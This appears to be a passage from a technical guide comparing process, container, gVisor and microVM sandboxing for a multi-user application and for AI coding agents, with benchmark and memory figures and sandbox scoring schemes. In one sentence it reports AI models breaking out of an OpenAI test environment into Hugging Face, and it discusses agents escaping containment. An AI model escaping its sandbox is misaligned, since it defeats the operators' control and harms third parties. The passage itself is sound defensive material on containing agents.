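User IDs and jails mostly add administrative work. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start, and an operator has to keep the guests' software up to date as well as the host's.

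### Who can still cross

Every arrangement leaves somebody with full control. It also leaves a less powerful party that can cross the boundary without becoming root.

| System | Most privileged party | What it can reach | Less privileged party that can also cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | root, including the monitor | every user's files | Bo, who can open his own files to others |
| UserFS | root | everything on the machine | the login program, which can act as any of the application's users |
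| jai | root | everything on the machine | Cy, if he runs the agent's code outside the jail |
| Binder | root and the process that assigns UIDs | every app's data | a relay that makes calls for several apps |
| Firecracker | root on the host | every guest's memory and disk | the control service, which assigns disks and passes on requests |
| Qubes OS | dom0 | every qube | a qube whose rules let it run commands in another |
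| Separate computers | an administrator of both | both computers | a login service that both computers trust |

The last column matters at least as much as the second. An attacker usually has to find a flaw to get root, but a login program or control service already handles everyone's requests, so an ordinary mistake there can send Bo's hotel bill to Ann.

### gVisor: a kernel in an ordinary process

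gVisor, a free program from Google, is an intermediate option between a container and a virtual machine. It runs a substitute kernel, the *Sentry*, as an ordinary process on the host. Suppose Ann's code opens receipt 416 in a gVisor sandbox:

1. Her program makes a system call to open the file.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry handles most calls itself, but it may not open files. It sends this request to a second process, the *Gofer*.
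4. The Gofer obtains the file from the host's kernel.
5. The Sentry returns the result to Ann's program.

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, found that the Sentry supported 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls and needed only 53 of the host's system calls to do so. Hostile code would therefore have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel reachable through those 53 calls.

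The blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) describes this as a bet that a small substitute kernel is easier to secure than all of Linux. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many memory errors, but it has still had security flaws. Since 2023, gVisor has by default intercepted calls without using the processor's virtualisation features, so it can run on rented servers that don't offer them. Programs in one sandbox share a Sentry, so Ann and Bo would each need their own sandbox.

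### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker on one machine

Anjali and colleagues also ran the same tests on plain Linux, containers, gVisor and Firecracker. They used one server with a ten-core Intel processor and 64 GB of memory, and recorded which lines of the host's kernel code ran.

| Measurement (2020) | Plain Linux | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host system calls allowed, of about 350 | all | all but 44 | 53 | 36 |
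| Host kernel lines run at least once | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| Network round trip | 146 µs | 149 µs | 319 µs | 371 µs |

The second row is surprising because gVisor and Firecracker are meant to keep programs away from the host's kernel, yet both caused more kernel code to run than plain Linux did. Much of the extra code was additional checks inside functions that containers also use, and some of the rest supported virtualisation. However, both systems called on the kernel less often. In the memory test, for example, one kernel function ran over a million times for containers, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker.

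These line counts are weak evidence about security because they cover only the code that four well-behaved test programs used, while an attacker would look for any code the sandbox leaves within reach. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a hint.

All four ran calculations at about the same speed. On a 10 Gb/s network, gVisor reached only 0.8 Gb/s, or 3.0 Gb/s when it used the host's networking code. Using the host's code also raised the number of permitted system calls from 53 to 68, which gave up some protection. The tests used a different interception method from today's default, so gVisor's current speeds may differ.

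Recent studies compare fewer mechanisms or measure something else. In Wang and Zheng's 2026 tests of the Redis database, 99% of requests finished within 0.51 milliseconds under Sandlock and 0.49 milliseconds without a sandbox. Docker, which shares the host's kernel, took about three times as long, so sharing a kernel doesn't by itself make a sandbox fast.

The most useful recent figures for gVisor come from *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company that uses it. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. These delays barely affected the agents because each reply from the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The slower reads would have a much larger effect on an application that spends its time reading receipts from disk.

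### Start-up time for a 50-millisecond task

Suppose the expenses application needs 50 milliseconds to process a receipt and starts a fresh sandbox each time. The share of the total time lost to start-up is the start-up time divided by the sum of both:

| Start-up | Comparable system | Total | Share lost to start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | Sandlock, about 6 ms | 55 ms | 9% |
| 100 ms | Firecracker's 2020 boot, under 125 ms | 150 ms | 67% |
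| 300 ms | restoring a Firecracker snapshot, 120–700 ms | 350 ms | 86% |

Ghosh, writing in 2026, puts Firecracker's boot in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which falls between the last two rows.

The 300-millisecond delay matters less in longer tasks. If the application also waits half a second for a language model, the delay falls to 35% of the total time. If Ann's microVM instead stays on while she submits 100 receipts, it falls to about 6%. The operator can reuse Ann's microVM for her own requests, but not for Bo's.

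### Memory for 1,000 users

AWS's Lambda service offered functions with as little as 128 MB of memory. Suppose each guest has that much and Firecracker adds 5 MB, the upper limit its developers gave. For 1,000 users this comes to 1,000 × 133 MB, or 133 GB. The table compares it with an assumed 20 MB for one ordinary process per user:

| Users with a running sandbox | MicroVMs, 133 MB each | Processes, 20 MB each |
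|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 133 GB | 20 GB |
| 300 | 39.9 GB | 6 GB |
| 50 (5%) | 6.65 GB | 1 GB |

The last row assumes that the operator shuts down idle sandboxes or saves them to disk, because idle sandboxes left running still cost money. *TideSand* (2026) found that agents use the processor in bursts but keep their memory occupied in between. Agache and colleagues estimated that memory made up about 40% of the price of a server, and therefore that an idle microVM cost about 40% as much as a busy one.

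An average of 5% can also be misleading. AWS relies on unrelated customers being busy at different times, but Agache and colleagues warn that users of one application tend to be busy at the same time. If expense claims are due on the last day of the month, for example, the middle row is a better guide.

A host can save memory by storing identical pages only once, which would help when every guest runs the same system. AWS advises against this for Firecracker because a guest may be able to learn from timing which pages it shares with another guest. Operators who follow that advice have to provide most of the 133 GB if everyone is active.

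### When another layer adds protection

An operator might count a chroot jail, separate UIDs and a caller check on a Unix socket as three barriers. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

But all three barriers depend on the same kernel. If half of each 1% comes from kernel flaws that defeat all three, the chance that all three fail together is at least 0.5%, or one in 200. That is 5,000 times the first figure, and adding a fourth barrier that depends on the same kernel would hardly change it.

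Even a simple request runs a lot of this shared code. In *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems*, Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded which kernel functions ran when a program created a network or Unix socket. They counted 299 functions across the variants they tested, and 214 when they allowed only Unix sockets.

Layers that share a kernel are still worthwhile against mistakes that affect only one of them:

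| What goes wrong | Chroot jail | Separate UIDs | Caller check | Virtual machine per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code exploits the kernel it runs on | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Someone leaves Bo's directory open to everybody | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Someone moves a directory out of Ann's jail while she is using it | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| The login program mistakes Ann for Bo | fails | fails | fails | fails |

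In the first row, the hostile code has taken over only Ann's guest kernel. The host's Linux kernel may have the same flaw, but code in the guest cannot make system calls to the host directly. The guest and host kernels are therefore less likely to fail together than a jail and a UID, though one flaw in KVM can still defeat both the virtual machine and the jailer.

The last row limits how well any combination can separate users. On each Lambda server, one program managed all of the hundreds or thousands of microVMs. If a program like that confuses two users once a year, stronger isolation between the guests won't prevent it.

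A 2024 flaw in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, shows how a second layer of isolation can help even when it doesn't add a second kernel. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, runc failed to close a file before it started a container, which gave programs inside access to the host's file system. The container's private view of the file system still worked, but it didn't apply to a file that was already open. File permissions still applied, so a program running under an ordinary UID could have reached much less than one running as root.

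Adding a layer can also weaken the others. The same post describes developers who switch on Docker's "privileged" mode to get a separate process list inside a container. That mode turns off the container's system-call filter and its limits on devices and root powers, so the result may be weaker than the original container.

### Scoring sandboxes

Several people have tried to make such comparisons easier by giving sandboxes scores. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* dates to March 2026, covers 26 products. It scores seven areas separately: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each area gets a strength from 0 to 4:

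| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no protection | an ordinary process with all its user's rights |
| 1 | the program can ignore the limit | a setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | a container |
| 3 | the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock or a system-call filter |
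| 4 | the thing to be protected isn't in the sandbox at all | a guest without a network card |

A longer version of the rules, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives gVisor a 3 for separation from the host and Firecracker a 4. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust each control.

The seven separate scores show a weakness that a single score would hide. The microVM service E2B gets 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its access keys from environment variables. According to the taxonomy, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys, which it calls "a false sense of security".

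Averaging the seven would make things worse. With missing areas counted as zero, E2B's average is 2.3. nono, which restricts agents through the computer's own kernel, averages 2.6 and would look safer overall, even though a kernel flaw could defeat it much more easily. The taxonomy's designer avoids averages for products, but the scores for each area have limits of their own:

- Separation from the host says nothing about separation between users. If one microVM ran the whole expenses application, it would score 4 while the faulty query still gave Ann Bo's hotel bill.
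- Most scores come from documentation. A program that tests sandboxes from inside is available, but *AST* warns that it can fail to recognise a virtual machine and score it 0 instead of 4.
- To combine two products, the taxonomy takes the higher score in each area. This assumes that neither weakens the other, which Docker's privileged mode shows is not always true.
- No score covers what happens after an escape, such as how quickly somebody notices and replaces stolen keys. TechRadar's article, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, makes this criticism.

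The scores also depend on what companies disclose. The TechRadar article mostly couldn't score the OpenAI test environment from which AI models broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026, because OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism.

Prasakis instead scored sandboxes by how many everyday development tasks they allow. Docker Sandboxes and his own SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests, and three competitors passed 12. The tests measured convenience, which affects whether people keep a sandbox switched on. He cautions against generalising from them.

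### A personal tool

The right combination depends on who uses the software and what an attacker would gain. Anthropic, for example, reports that its three main agent products serve different audiences and that each needed its own containment design. Kingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, says a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a local coding agent, but not for testing an AI's hacking abilities.

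When Cy runs a coding agent on his own computer, giving it a separate UID, as jai's strict mode does, protects his private files and uses almost no extra memory. Because jai leaves the network open, he should add a firewall rule that limits where the agent's account can connect, and give the agent only keys that he can easily replace. He should also review the code it writes before running that code outside the jail.

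Experts disagree about whether this is enough. *AST* requires a microVM for all generated code that nobody has reviewed. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* describes limits enforced by the computer's own kernel as reasonable on a developer's machine, assuming the agent is mostly helpful and sometimes confused. That post dates from February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and its assumption is now weaker for highly capable agents. A separate UID is still reasonable while Cy supervises the agent, but a microVM is better if the agent works alone for hours or installs packages from strangers.

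### A small office application

Suppose 50 employees use the expenses application. The company knows them all, expects mistakes more than attacks, and stores the receipts as files. It could combine the UserFS arrangement, in which each employee has a UID and a directory tree, with the mail service's caller check.

The whole application should also run in one virtual machine, without access to the internet or payroll. Hostile code that exploits the kernel could still read everyone's receipts, but it would need another flaw to reach the company's other systems.

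UIDs are preferable here because they require less administration. The company would have only one guest system to maintain and no control service to write. Memory isn't a deciding factor, since separate microVMs for all 50 employees would need only 6.65 GB even if everyone were active, which an ordinary server can provide. If the application also held bank details or medical bills, or used many unreviewed packages, a microVM for each employee would probably be worth the extra work.

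### A public service

The operator of a service that anyone can join has to assume that some users will upload code or files designed to break out. Each user then needs a separate microVM, and each Firecracker process needs its own UID and jail. gVisor is a reasonable substitute where virtualisation isn't available or its start-up time matters more. Access keys should stay outside the guests, and each guest should be able to contact only the services it needs. The company in Maiti's report combined gVisor with both of these measures.

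Leaks through the processor also matter more when strangers share a server. AWS turns off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core, and advises operators to check that the host kernel's protections against such leaks are on. Both measures can reduce performance, so a particular server may not reach the 2020 speeds in the first table.

The control service and the database need the most careful human review, because every user depends on them. If the service also holds something that would be disastrous to lose, such as the keys to everyone's bank accounts, the operator should keep it on a separate computer that accepts only a few simple requests.
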